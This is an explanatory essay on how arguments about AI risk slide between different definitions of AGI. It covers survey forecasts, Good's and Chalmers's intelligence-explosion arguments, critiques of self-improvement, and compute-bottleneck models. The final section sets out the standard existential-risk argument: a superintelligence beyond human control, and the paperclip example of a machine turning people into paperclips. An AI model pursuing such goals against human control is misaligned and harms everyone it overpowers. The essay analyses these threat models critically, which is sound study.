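# Switching between capability thresholds in arguments about AI risk

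## What it means to switch thresholds in an argument

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually combine a forecast of when AI systems will reach some level of ability with a claim about the harm that systems at some level could do. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that a system either has or has not reached, such as "does most jobs as well as a typical worker" or "beats every human at every cognitive task". An argument switches thresholds when its forecast is about one level, its claim about danger is about a higher one, and nothing in it connects the two. The switch is easy to miss because people use one label, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for many levels.

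An invented example shows the pattern:

1. AGI is likely by 2030.
2. AGI would be able to overpower humanity.
3. So AI able to overpower humanity is likely by 2030.

Suppose a reader asks for evidence. For line 1, the arguer cites progress in programming and office work, and forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work. For line 2, the arguer describes a machine that is better than all humans at everything and could out-plan any government that tried to stop it. Each line may well be true at its own threshold, but the conclusion does not follow, because a system could do most of the world's paid work and still lose to the best human strategists.

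Using one meaning of "AGI" throughout fixes the logic but leaves one line without the defence it needs. This is line 2 if "AGI" means "does most economically valuable work", and line 1 if it means "better than all humans at everything".

### Validity, equivocation and two near relations

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is a valid one with true premises. The entry gives an example that is valid but not sound: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The AGI argument has the opposite fault. Because the meaning of "AGI" changes partway through, the premises may be true and still not support the conclusion.

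An argument that switches thresholds may still have a true conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a flaw in one argument for a conclusion is not enough reason to reject the conclusion. Finding a threshold switch in an argument for AI risk is therefore not evidence about the size of the risk.

The traditional name for this fault is equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines an equivocating argument as one in which a term occurs at least twice and changes its meaning between uses. In the standard example, death is the end of life, the end of life is happiness, and therefore death is happiness. "End" means stopping in the first premise and purpose in the second.

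Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, disagrees about where the fault lies. On his account, a person equivocates when every reading that makes her argument valid leaves her without reasons for at least one premise. Take the argument that bats are mammals, bats have handles, and so some mammals have handles. It is valid if the speaker means the same thing by "bat" throughout. But if she means the animal, she has no reason to believe that bats have handles, and if she means the sporting kind, she has no reason to believe that they are mammals. The wording alone often doesn't show whether someone is equivocating. In an example Stoneham adapts, someone argues that equality between all people is impossible because people differ, that socialism presupposes equality, and that socialism is therefore mistaken. Whether she equivocates depends on what reasons she can give for each premise once she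 has specified whether "equality" means equal outcomes or equal treatment.

Stoneham's version suits arguments about AI better than the textbook one. A writer accused of switching thresholds can always answer, perhaps truthfully, that she meant the same thing by "AGI" throughout. Her argument still depends on whether her evidence for the date and her evidence for the danger both concern that one thing. Stoneham adds that a speaker can equivocate even in a single assertion, by intending one sense and giving reasons that support only the other. An example is asserting "AGI is likely by 2030" in the strong sense and supporting it with a survey about the weak one.

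Equivocation requires ambiguity, which is when a word has more than one meaning. This is different from vagueness, which is when a word has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that most words are both. "Child" can mean anyone's offspring or only a young one, and in the second sense no exact birthday ends childhood. A speaker can remove an ambiguity by saying which meaning she intends, but any borderline cases remain because they are part of that meaning. "AGI" is also both ambiguous and vague. Adopting the definition in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, removes the ambiguity, but the "most" in "most economically valuable work" is still vague. Ambiguity is usually worse for an argument's validity, because two premises about the same vague threshold can still support a conclusion about it.

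A motte-and-bailey is a related manoeuvre that people often confuse with equivocation. Shackel (2005) introduced the name in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* to criticise writers who advance an exciting claim, retreat to a dull but defensible one under criticism, and then return to the exciting claim. It refers to a medieval castle whose defenders left the bailey, which was pleasant land but hard to defend, and withdrew to a stone tower called the motte until the attackers gave up. In the AI debate, the bailey might be "machines will soon be able to overpower us" and the motte "AI will take over a lot of office work". Sceptics can make the same move, with "AI is no danger" as the bailey and "this year's chatbot cannot seize power" as the motte.

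In a later blog post, Shackel insisted that a motte-and-bailey is strictly neither a fallacy nor an equivocation, because it is a body of claims and not an argument. No word has to change its meaning. Someone commits a fallacy when they offer the case for the motte as though it were a case for the bailey. If one person in a debate defends the modest claim and another asserts the bold one, their shared position may be open to Shackel's complaint even though neither has argued invalidly. To charge someone with switching thresholds, a critic has to identify a single argument in which the switch occurs.

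### The logic of weak and strong thresholds

A capability threshold S is stronger than a threshold W when any system that reaches S must also reach W, but a system can reach W without reaching S. For example, a machine better than all humans at everything is also better than humans at most paid work, but a machine could be better than humans at most paid work without being better at everything.

Some conclusions about one level also hold for the other. If S arrives by 2030, W will have arrived by then too. If W is decades away, S is at least as far off. If every system that reaches W is dangerous, so is every system that reaches S, since any system that reaches S also reaches W.

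Threshold switches go in the opposite direction. "W by 2030" does not imply "S by 2030", just as a climber who reaches base camp by Friday may not reach the summit by Friday. Nor does "S is dangerous" imply "W is dangerous". Tigers are dangerous and every tiger is a mammal, but most mammals are harmless.

The same holds when the premises are probabilities. Because S requires W,

P(S by 2030) ≤ P(W by 2030).

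The chance of reaching the strong threshold by a given date is therefore at most the chance of reaching the weak one, and could be far lower. If the chance of W by 2030 is 70 per cent, the chance of S by 2030 could be anywhere from zero to 70 per cent.

An arguer can close the gap by stating a bridging premise, a claim that connects the threshold in one premise to the threshold required for the conclusion. One of the two kinds is a progress bridge, the claim that AI at W will soon lead to AI at S, for instance because systems that good will take over AI research and speed it up. If the conclusion includes a date, the premise must specify how soon. Suppose the chance of W by 2028 is 60 per cent and, given that, the chance that S follows within two years is 50 per cent. Then the chance of S by 2030 is at least 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. With a lag of twenty years, the same premise would not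 support a conclusion about 2030, even if W were certain to lead to S eventually.

A sufficiency bridge is the claim that AI at W is already enough for the danger, so the argument no longer needs S. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues along these lines that an AI system may be a serious national security concern even if it does not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. It singles out sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A sufficiency bridge holds only for the danger it names. Showing that a system could help someone release a pathogen does not show that the system could overpower humanity, and an argument that treats the first as evidence enough for the second is switching between harms rather than between capability thresholds.

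Authors sometimes leave out a bridging premise because their usual readers take it for granted, which is not necessarily a fault. "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" also lacks a premise, and many logicians would simply supply it. But that premise, that bachelors are not married, is true by definition. The claim that one level of AI will lead to another within two years, or is already enough for catastrophe, is a substantial prediction about the world. It is fair to the author to supply that claim, but the author still needs to give evidence for it.

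Sceptics can make the reverse mistake when they argue that danger is far off because S is far off. This follows only if S is necessary for danger, so they have to show that it is. Someone arguing from W to early danger has to show that W is sufficient for danger, or leads quickly to something that is. An account of how a superintelligent machine would defeat us establishes only that S is sufficient for danger, which is not enough to complete either argument.

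### How thresholds differ

Using letters for thresholds oversimplifies them, because real definitions of AGI differ in several respects at once. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes dozens of related but non-equivalent definitions of intelligence and AGI, with no shared rule for deciding when a system qualifies. It discusses the 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People on both sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted.

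Thresholds can differ in which tasks they include. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, describes a shift in recent years from AI that can do everything a human can do to AI that can do just about all the *cognitive* tasks. She calls the difference huge because occupations vary so much in how physical they are. The line between cognitive and physical work is also unclear. An event planner could in principle do the job by video call, but would probably do it worse without ever having walked through the venue.

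Definitions also vary in whether they require most, virtually all, or all of the tasks. The fullest attempt to organize such choices is *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced a scale called Levels of AGI. Morris and colleagues declined to name a percentage, but they expected the right figure to be very high and probably below 100, since individual people are generally intelligent without being able to do everything.

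The threshold also depends on which humans the machine has to match. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in ability, schooling and access to tools. The choice of comparison group greatly changes the result. The average adult cannot perform surgery, so a robot could operate better than the average adult and still be a very poor surgeon. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. They would compare its English prose, for example, with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

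Reliability and cost get less attention, though both can determine whether a capability matters. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI because they could attempt such a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that a system that does mathematics but isn't reliably correct has breadth but not yet enough performance. A machine that drafts a contract for a million dollars is capable of the task but too expensive to replace lawyers.

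Autonomy is another separate matter. OpenAI's definition includes it, while the Levels of AGI framework gives it its own scale, from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous agent, because people may choose to restrict a very capable system's autonomy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system might qualify as AGI on an economic definition but lack the autonomous pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. A forecast of AGI in the economic sense would then provide little information about autonomous goal pursuit.

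Finally, a threshold may concern what a system could do or what people actually use it for. Morris and colleagues prefer the first, since law, custom or caution can delay the use of a capable system for years. By contrast, according to reporting cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft counts AGI as achieved only when OpenAI develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

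The table lists some definitions in use. The definitions from OpenAI, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis and AI researcher François Chollet come from a list compiled by Toner. Those from the philosopher Nick Bostrom come from *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term by jasmi.news.

| Definition | What the system must do | Tasks | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AGI | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", with high autonomy | Most paid work | Unspecified |
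| Google DeepMind, "Competent AGI" | Perform at or above the middle of the skilled population | Most cognitive tasks | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Google DeepMind, "Artificial Superintelligence" | Outperform everyone | A wide range of non-physical tasks | 100% of humans |
| Hassabis, AGI | "exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can" | All cognitive capabilities | Unspecified |
| Chollet, AGI | "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data" | No fixed list | None stated |
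| Bostrom, high-level machine intelligence | Carry out most human professions | Most professions | A typical human |
| Bostrom, superintelligence | "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans, by a wide margin |

Google DeepMind's two entries are levels on the same scale, Levels of AGI. Its general column starts at "Emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and the framework placed the chatbots of 2023 there. The next levels are "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, and "Exceptional" at the 99th, followed by superintelligence, which is above everybody. The thresholds are nested by construction, so a system at the 99th percentile on most tasks is also at or above the 50th percentile on most tasks.

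The ladder shows how far apart two uses of "AGI" can be. Morris and colleagues judge that "Competent" fits many existing definitions of AGI, while OpenAI's labour-replacing definition better matches "Exceptional", two rungs up. They expect mass job displacement around "Expert" and think many concerns about existential risk are most likely to arise at "Exceptional" and above. They base these placements on judgement, without experiments. But anyone who accepts them cannot rely on a forecast of Competent AGI alone to argue that the dangers of the top two rungs will follow.

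### Jagged capability

Toner's 2026 essay explains why such distinctions seemed for a long time to make little practical difference. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it would have met all the usual definitions of AGI at roughly the same time, and anyone who confused two of them would have been wrong by only a few months. In effect, everybody used the assumption of smooth progress as a progress bridge, though hardly anybody stated it.

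AI capability has turned out to be jagged, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd described the systems of early 2026 as superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at coding tasks several hours long. But almost anyone could outdo them at running a project lasting more than about two days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

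*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a second Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to measure this. For each task, the method subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides the result by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, human entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the average and in about the top 3 per cent. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the same model scored 41 per cent, or 1.02 standard deviations below average. The standard deviation of these adjusted scores across tasks gives an index of the model's jaggedness, which was 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The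 index fell to 0.91 for the later Gemini 3 Pro, mostly because that model was no longer weak at the puzzles.

Two tasks are far too few to show a trend, and the paper presents the figures only as an illustration. The mathematics score is relative to people good enough to enter the competition, whom the paper treats as an expert sample, while the puzzle score is not relative to experts. Different comparison groups would have produced a different shape.

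Because AI systems are jagged, with uneven capabilities, they meet different definitions of AGI at different times. Toner calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud" of many related points that looked like a single point from far away. Twenty years ago it was enough to point roughly towards the cloud, but today's systems are inside it, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others'. That is why serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. In Toner's example, three people use the word in one conversation. One means a 2025 chatbot equipped with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third a machine that works just like a human brain, consciousness included.

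People disagree about how long the gaps will last. Some expect AI to fill in its own gaps once it can automate AI research, and Morris, Altman and colleagues allow that a sufficiently advanced system might do so. Toner doubts that the gaps will close soon. She notes that developers can train a model hard on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and code, but have no comparable signal for business strategy. Much working knowledge is in people's heads or in out-of-date documents, where a model cannot read it. In some settings, opponents try to make the system fail, and much work is physical. She grants that the other camp may be right, and says that AI could be very disruptive in the short run even if the gaps last. If they do close quickly, the distance between W and S shrinks, but an argument that relies on this is using a progress bridge and must support it like any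 other.

Jaggedness, the unevenness of a system's abilities, can also support an argument for early danger. Morris, Altman and colleagues treat a system's level on the AGI ladder as a floor, with spikes of higher ability above it. They leave open whether a merely "Competent" floor, combined with the wrong spikes, could bring risks that people had expected only from higher levels. Showing this would provide a sufficiency bridge, a reason to think the lower level is enough for those risks. Until someone does, the possibility can't support a conclusion.

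Some pairs of thresholds are not nested, so neither is stronger than the other. A system with every human cognitive ability but no body might fail OpenAI's test in an economy that still depends on physical labour, and a system that passes the test might lack some cognitive ability that nobody pays for. Chollet's criterion is not nested with either threshold, since a machine could have learned most existing jobs from its training data and still be poor at learning a new one. Fully automated AI research and AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, two of the milestones that Toner would prefer people to name explicitly, are not nested either. A laboratory might fully automate AI research with systems that continue to depend on human-run power stations for decades. A forecast for one such threshold puts no upper or lower bound on a forecast for the other, so an argument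 that moves between them in either direction needs a further premise connecting them.

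## The step from human-level machines to superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the best-known argument that one very capable machine would soon lead to far more capable ones. The key passage is three sentences long, and Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote it in full. It has five steps:

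1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

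Line 3 depends on the word "all" in the definition. If a machine far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one of them, then it far surpasses everyone at designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers explains in *The Singularity* (2010) why it could then improve on itself. Because it is a better designer than any human, it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is at most as intelligent as their best, so it can design something more intelligent than itself.

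The definition does not guarantee line 4. An explosion requires the machines to actually make improvements, and those improvements have to keep coming at a useful size, so "unquestionably" is too strong. But Good never changes thresholds, because all five lines are about the same kind of machine. His forecast was also about that kind of machine. In a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth, he judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

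### A weaker forecast in front of Good's argument

If a machine surpasses people at *most* intellectual activities, designing machines may be one of the exceptions. If it matches a typical person at everything, it can't design an AI system, because a typical person can't. In both cases line 3 no longer follows.

The most widely cited early survey of experts concerned this weaker kind of machine. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when they expected "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They avoided the phrase "human-level" because they thought it elusive and likely to put people off. They later wished they had specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions in which most people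 work.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040, and the median date for a 90 per cent chance was 2075. The survey also asked how likely it is that, within two years or within thirty years of HLMI existing, someone will have built a machine that far outperforms every human in most professions. The answers estimate the probability of progress from HLMI to superintelligence within each period.

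| Group | Responses | Even chance of HLMI by (median) | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Long-run impact of HLMI bad or extremely bad (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 19% |
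| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 31% |

The overall medians give a chance of at least 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 per cent, of superintelligence by 2070. For the most cited authors, the chance by 2080 is at least 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. Someone who argues that superintelligence will arrive almost as soon as HLMI has to use the two-year answer, which gives a chance of at least 5 per cent by 2042. These products are rough, since multiplying two medians does not give any actual respondent's view, and the lag might depend on when HLMI arrives. They still show how much a forecast changes when it moves from HLMI to superintelligence.

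The survey is a weak measure of expert opinion. Only 31 per cent of the people invited replied. Participants in the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 responses, and their answers about superintelligence were the most confident. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to take part because he thought the questionnaire was biased.

The definitions also shifted as people reported the results. In their conclusion, Müller and Bostrom replaced HLMI with "overall human ability", which sounds broader than ability in most professions. They also called the machine in their follow-up question superintelligence, although it has to excel only in most professions and Bostrom's usual definition covers virtually all domains. Müller and Cannon, summarising the standard argument for existential risk, quote Good and then cite the survey's date for machines of "roughly human level". They say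 these machines could improve themselves, which would link human-level machines to superintelligence. Good's reasoning cannot support that link, because it relies on superhuman skill at designing machines, which his definition guarantees but the survey's does not.

The survey's most alarming figure also concerns the weaker threshold. Müller and Bostrom discuss the 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome under the heading of superintelligence, but they had asked respondents to assume only that HLMI exists and to judge its overall long-run impact. Someone who expected HLMI to cause wars, and never expected superintelligence, could have contributed to that figure. The figure is therefore evidence about the danger of HLMI, however the harm comes about, and an argument that uses it that way does not need to show that HLMI would lead to superintelligence.

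### Chalmers's three levels

Chalmers's version of the argument shows how to cross several thresholds without equivocating. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has a premise for each step:

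1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

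A survey about human-level machines can support line 1 but not the other lines. Someone who doubts the conclusion can say which premise they reject. The timing is also explicit, but very loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so anyone arguing for a conclusion about the 2030s has to defend versions of all three premises with much shorter time limits.

Chalmers uses Good's reasoning only at line 3. An AI with average human intelligence is no better at designing machines than an average person, so he needs another way to get from AI to AI+. He argues that people will produce AI by an *extendible method*, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If they do, it follows from the definition that they will soon be able to extend the method and that the result will be AI+. The only substantial premise is therefore that the method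 will be extendible.

Some methods of producing human-level intelligence are not extendible, because improving them does not produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one example, since Chalmers points out that doing it better does not produce geniuses. Emulating a human brain on a computer might produce AI, but past a certain point, making the emulation more accurate would not make it more intelligent. He expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, since people can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. He also expects a method that is not extendible to help researchers find one that is.

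Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI has relied heavily on internet data and expert demonstrations, and that humans may struggle to demonstrate useful behaviour to superhuman systems. Training by imitation is therefore not obviously extendible past the human level. In mathematics and coding, developers also train models on the models' own attempts, using automatic checks of whether each attempt succeeded. This method does not need a human who can already do the task, so it looks extendible where success is easy to check, which is a narrower claim than Chalmers's premise.

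To support line 3, Chalmers imagines a sequence of machines, each created by the one before and more intelligent by at least a fixed ratio. He assumes what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that a machine's ability to design other intelligent machines grows in proportion to its own intelligence. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine still improves on its designer, but the sequence never gets more than about 21 per cent above the start and so doesn't reach superintelligence.

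### Whether the improvements would keep coming

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), disputes this assumption of sustained growth. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that there is good evidence that they would then improve themselves until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

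Chalmers gives only brief direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observes that a relatively small difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average human led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also says that Chalmers "equivocates between intelligence and design capacities", because the premise is about intelligence and the example is about design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. This fault is in the evidence for one premise, as Chalmers's three levels are consistent. Thorstad adds that restating the premise in terms of design capacity would not solve the problem,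 because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that Turing's lead over the average person was small.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort applied divided by the difficulty of each improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom instead assumes that improvements become easier as the system becomes more intelligent, so growth is faster and intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months. He supports this by supposing that computing systems doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites economic research showing that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because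 companies spent far more on research.

Thorstad objects that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easier ideas run out no matter who is looking for them.

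He also objects that growth stalls at bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Improving hardware involves mining, building factories and generating power, and any of these might hold up the rest.

Thorstad's argument from measured performance is less convincing. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in areas such as chess, Go and weather prediction, and infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. But the chess and Go results use Elo ratings. Every 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had already noted that an explosion on one scale of intelligence may disappear on another. The scale therefore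 has to match what people care about, and neither Elo points nor odds of winning measure the ability to design AI.

#### Growing difficulty against a growing workforce

Research can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Chan and colleagues examine this possibility for software. If AI systems do all the research, any advance that makes them more efficient lets the same chips run more of them. Whether research speeds up then depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

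If *r* is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much effort as the one before. The AI workforce has doubled, so the next doubling takes twice as long and progress slows. If *r* is 1, the effort required and the workforce both double, so the pace is constant. If *r* is 1.5, the effort required rises by a factor of about 1.6 while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes about 80 per cent as long as the last.

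Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. These estimates account for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they are more relevant than figures for drugs or computer chips because they come from AI itself. But the data are limited and the estimates are very uncertain. Thorstad's warning about extrapolation also still applies. A famous 1960 model, for example, projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

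#### Computing power as a bottleneck

Researchers also need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put both of Thorstad's objections into one equation:

Rate of improvement in algorithms = θ*A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

Here *A* is the quality of algorithms, *K* is the compute available for research, *L* is the research labour of humans and AI systems, and *F* describes how compute and labour combine. The constant θ sets the scale. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, some research effort is wasted, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work.

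The bottleneck depends on a further number, σ, which measures how easily labour can substitute for compute. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing better experiments, and an explosion occurs if φ + λ is greater than 1, as it would be with values of 0.4 and 0.8. If σ is below 1, scarce compute limits what any number of researchers can do, and an explosion occurs only if φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

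They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using changes in the balance of compute and staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that labour substitutes easily for compute. In a second model, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. This gave –0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

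The two results conflict, and researchers cannot tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, for example, that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. To resolve the disagreement, researchers need to find out whether small experiments remain a good guide to very large systems. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. They add that some training runs now take three months or more, and that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

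#### Speedups that stop short of an explosion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2025 that AGI does not imply that superintelligence is imminent. They give two reasons. They expect innovation and adoption in the wider world to happen at human speed, even if AI methods improve very quickly. They also doubt that automation can make AI research arbitrarily fast, because compute and money are limited, some data must be collected from people and the physical world, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas.

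Narayanan and Kapoor's first reason is a reason to expect a delay between new AI methods and their effects on the world. It therefore bears on the later step from superintelligence to harm, not on whether superintelligence arrives. The second reason challenges the progress bridge, but the bridge does not require unlimited acceleration. A tenfold speedup that lasted a few years and then stopped might still take AI well past the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about self-improvement and recommend early warning systems for it.

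Thorstad also leaves room for a limited speedup. He says that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, but become one when the goal is many orders of magnitude away. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, replies with a similar distinction between weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much better supported. An argument based on the weak version doesn't need the extreme growth that Thorstad criticises, but it does need a sufficiency bridge, a reason to think that the more modest outcome is dangerous enough. Thorstad says that it takes more argument to show that less powerful systems could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.

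### The threshold that would start the process

These arguments concern what happens once AI can do AI research, which is a different threshold from doing most jobs as well as a typical human. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the path to superintelligence "need not start at the human level". A system far below human level overall could begin the process if it could improve itself or design better successors, though he thought it unclear whether such a system was possible.

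He also restated the argument without any general notion of intelligence. This version requires a self-amplifying capacity, *G*, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with more still. His example is programming ability. It also requires that a large enough increase in *G* brings an increase in some other capacity, *H*, that people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war. If both conditions hold and nothing intervenes, both *G* and *H* explode.

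In 2026, the most discussed candidate for *G* is skill at AI research. Chan and colleagues think that AI companies may automate their own research before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and offers a large competitive advantage. Good required a machine far better than everyone at everything, but on this newer account matching experts in one field might be enough, because a developer could run the equivalent of so many experts. Chan and colleagues estimate that if such systems cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's existing compute could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers.

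This threshold covers a narrower range of tasks than HLMI but requires a higher level of ability, and a system could reach either one without the other. It could automate AI research but be useless as a nurse or an event planner, or do most jobs as well as a typical worker but never have an original idea about machine learning. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that AGI could arrive long before or long after recursive self-improvement. The survey date of 2040 for HLMI is the wrong starting point for either side of this argument, because an intelligence explosion could begin before AI can do most jobs, or still not have begun long afterwards.

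Starting from a narrow threshold makes Chalmers's second condition harder to meet. If a machine is good only at AI research, we have to ask whether its skill at research will bring other skills with it. That question doesn't arise for a machine that is already better than everyone at everything. The phrase "intelligence explosion" can hide this step. Whitfill and Wu use it for explosive growth in the quality of algorithms, which immediately means more copies of an AI system for the same compute. They get explosive growth in the systems' intelligence only by assuming, in a footnote, that intelligence keeps rising without limit as effective training compute grows.

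Chalmers suspected that enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion interesting, but he called the strength of the correlation an open question. One reason to expect them to rise together is that a system skilled at design could build successors with the other abilities, even if it lacked them itself. One reason for doubt, given by Chan and colleagues, is that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system works, while progress in biology may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. They accept that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general. An explosion in AI research might therefore produce some dangerous abilities within months, while others take longer because they depend on laboratory experiments.

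## Two meanings of intelligence in the standard argument for existential risk

An intelligence explosion would make machines far more capable, but catastrophe also depends on what those machines would try to do. Many arguments for existential risk, here meaning a danger of human extinction, therefore also use the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. The thesis is that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on which final goal it could have. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

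Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

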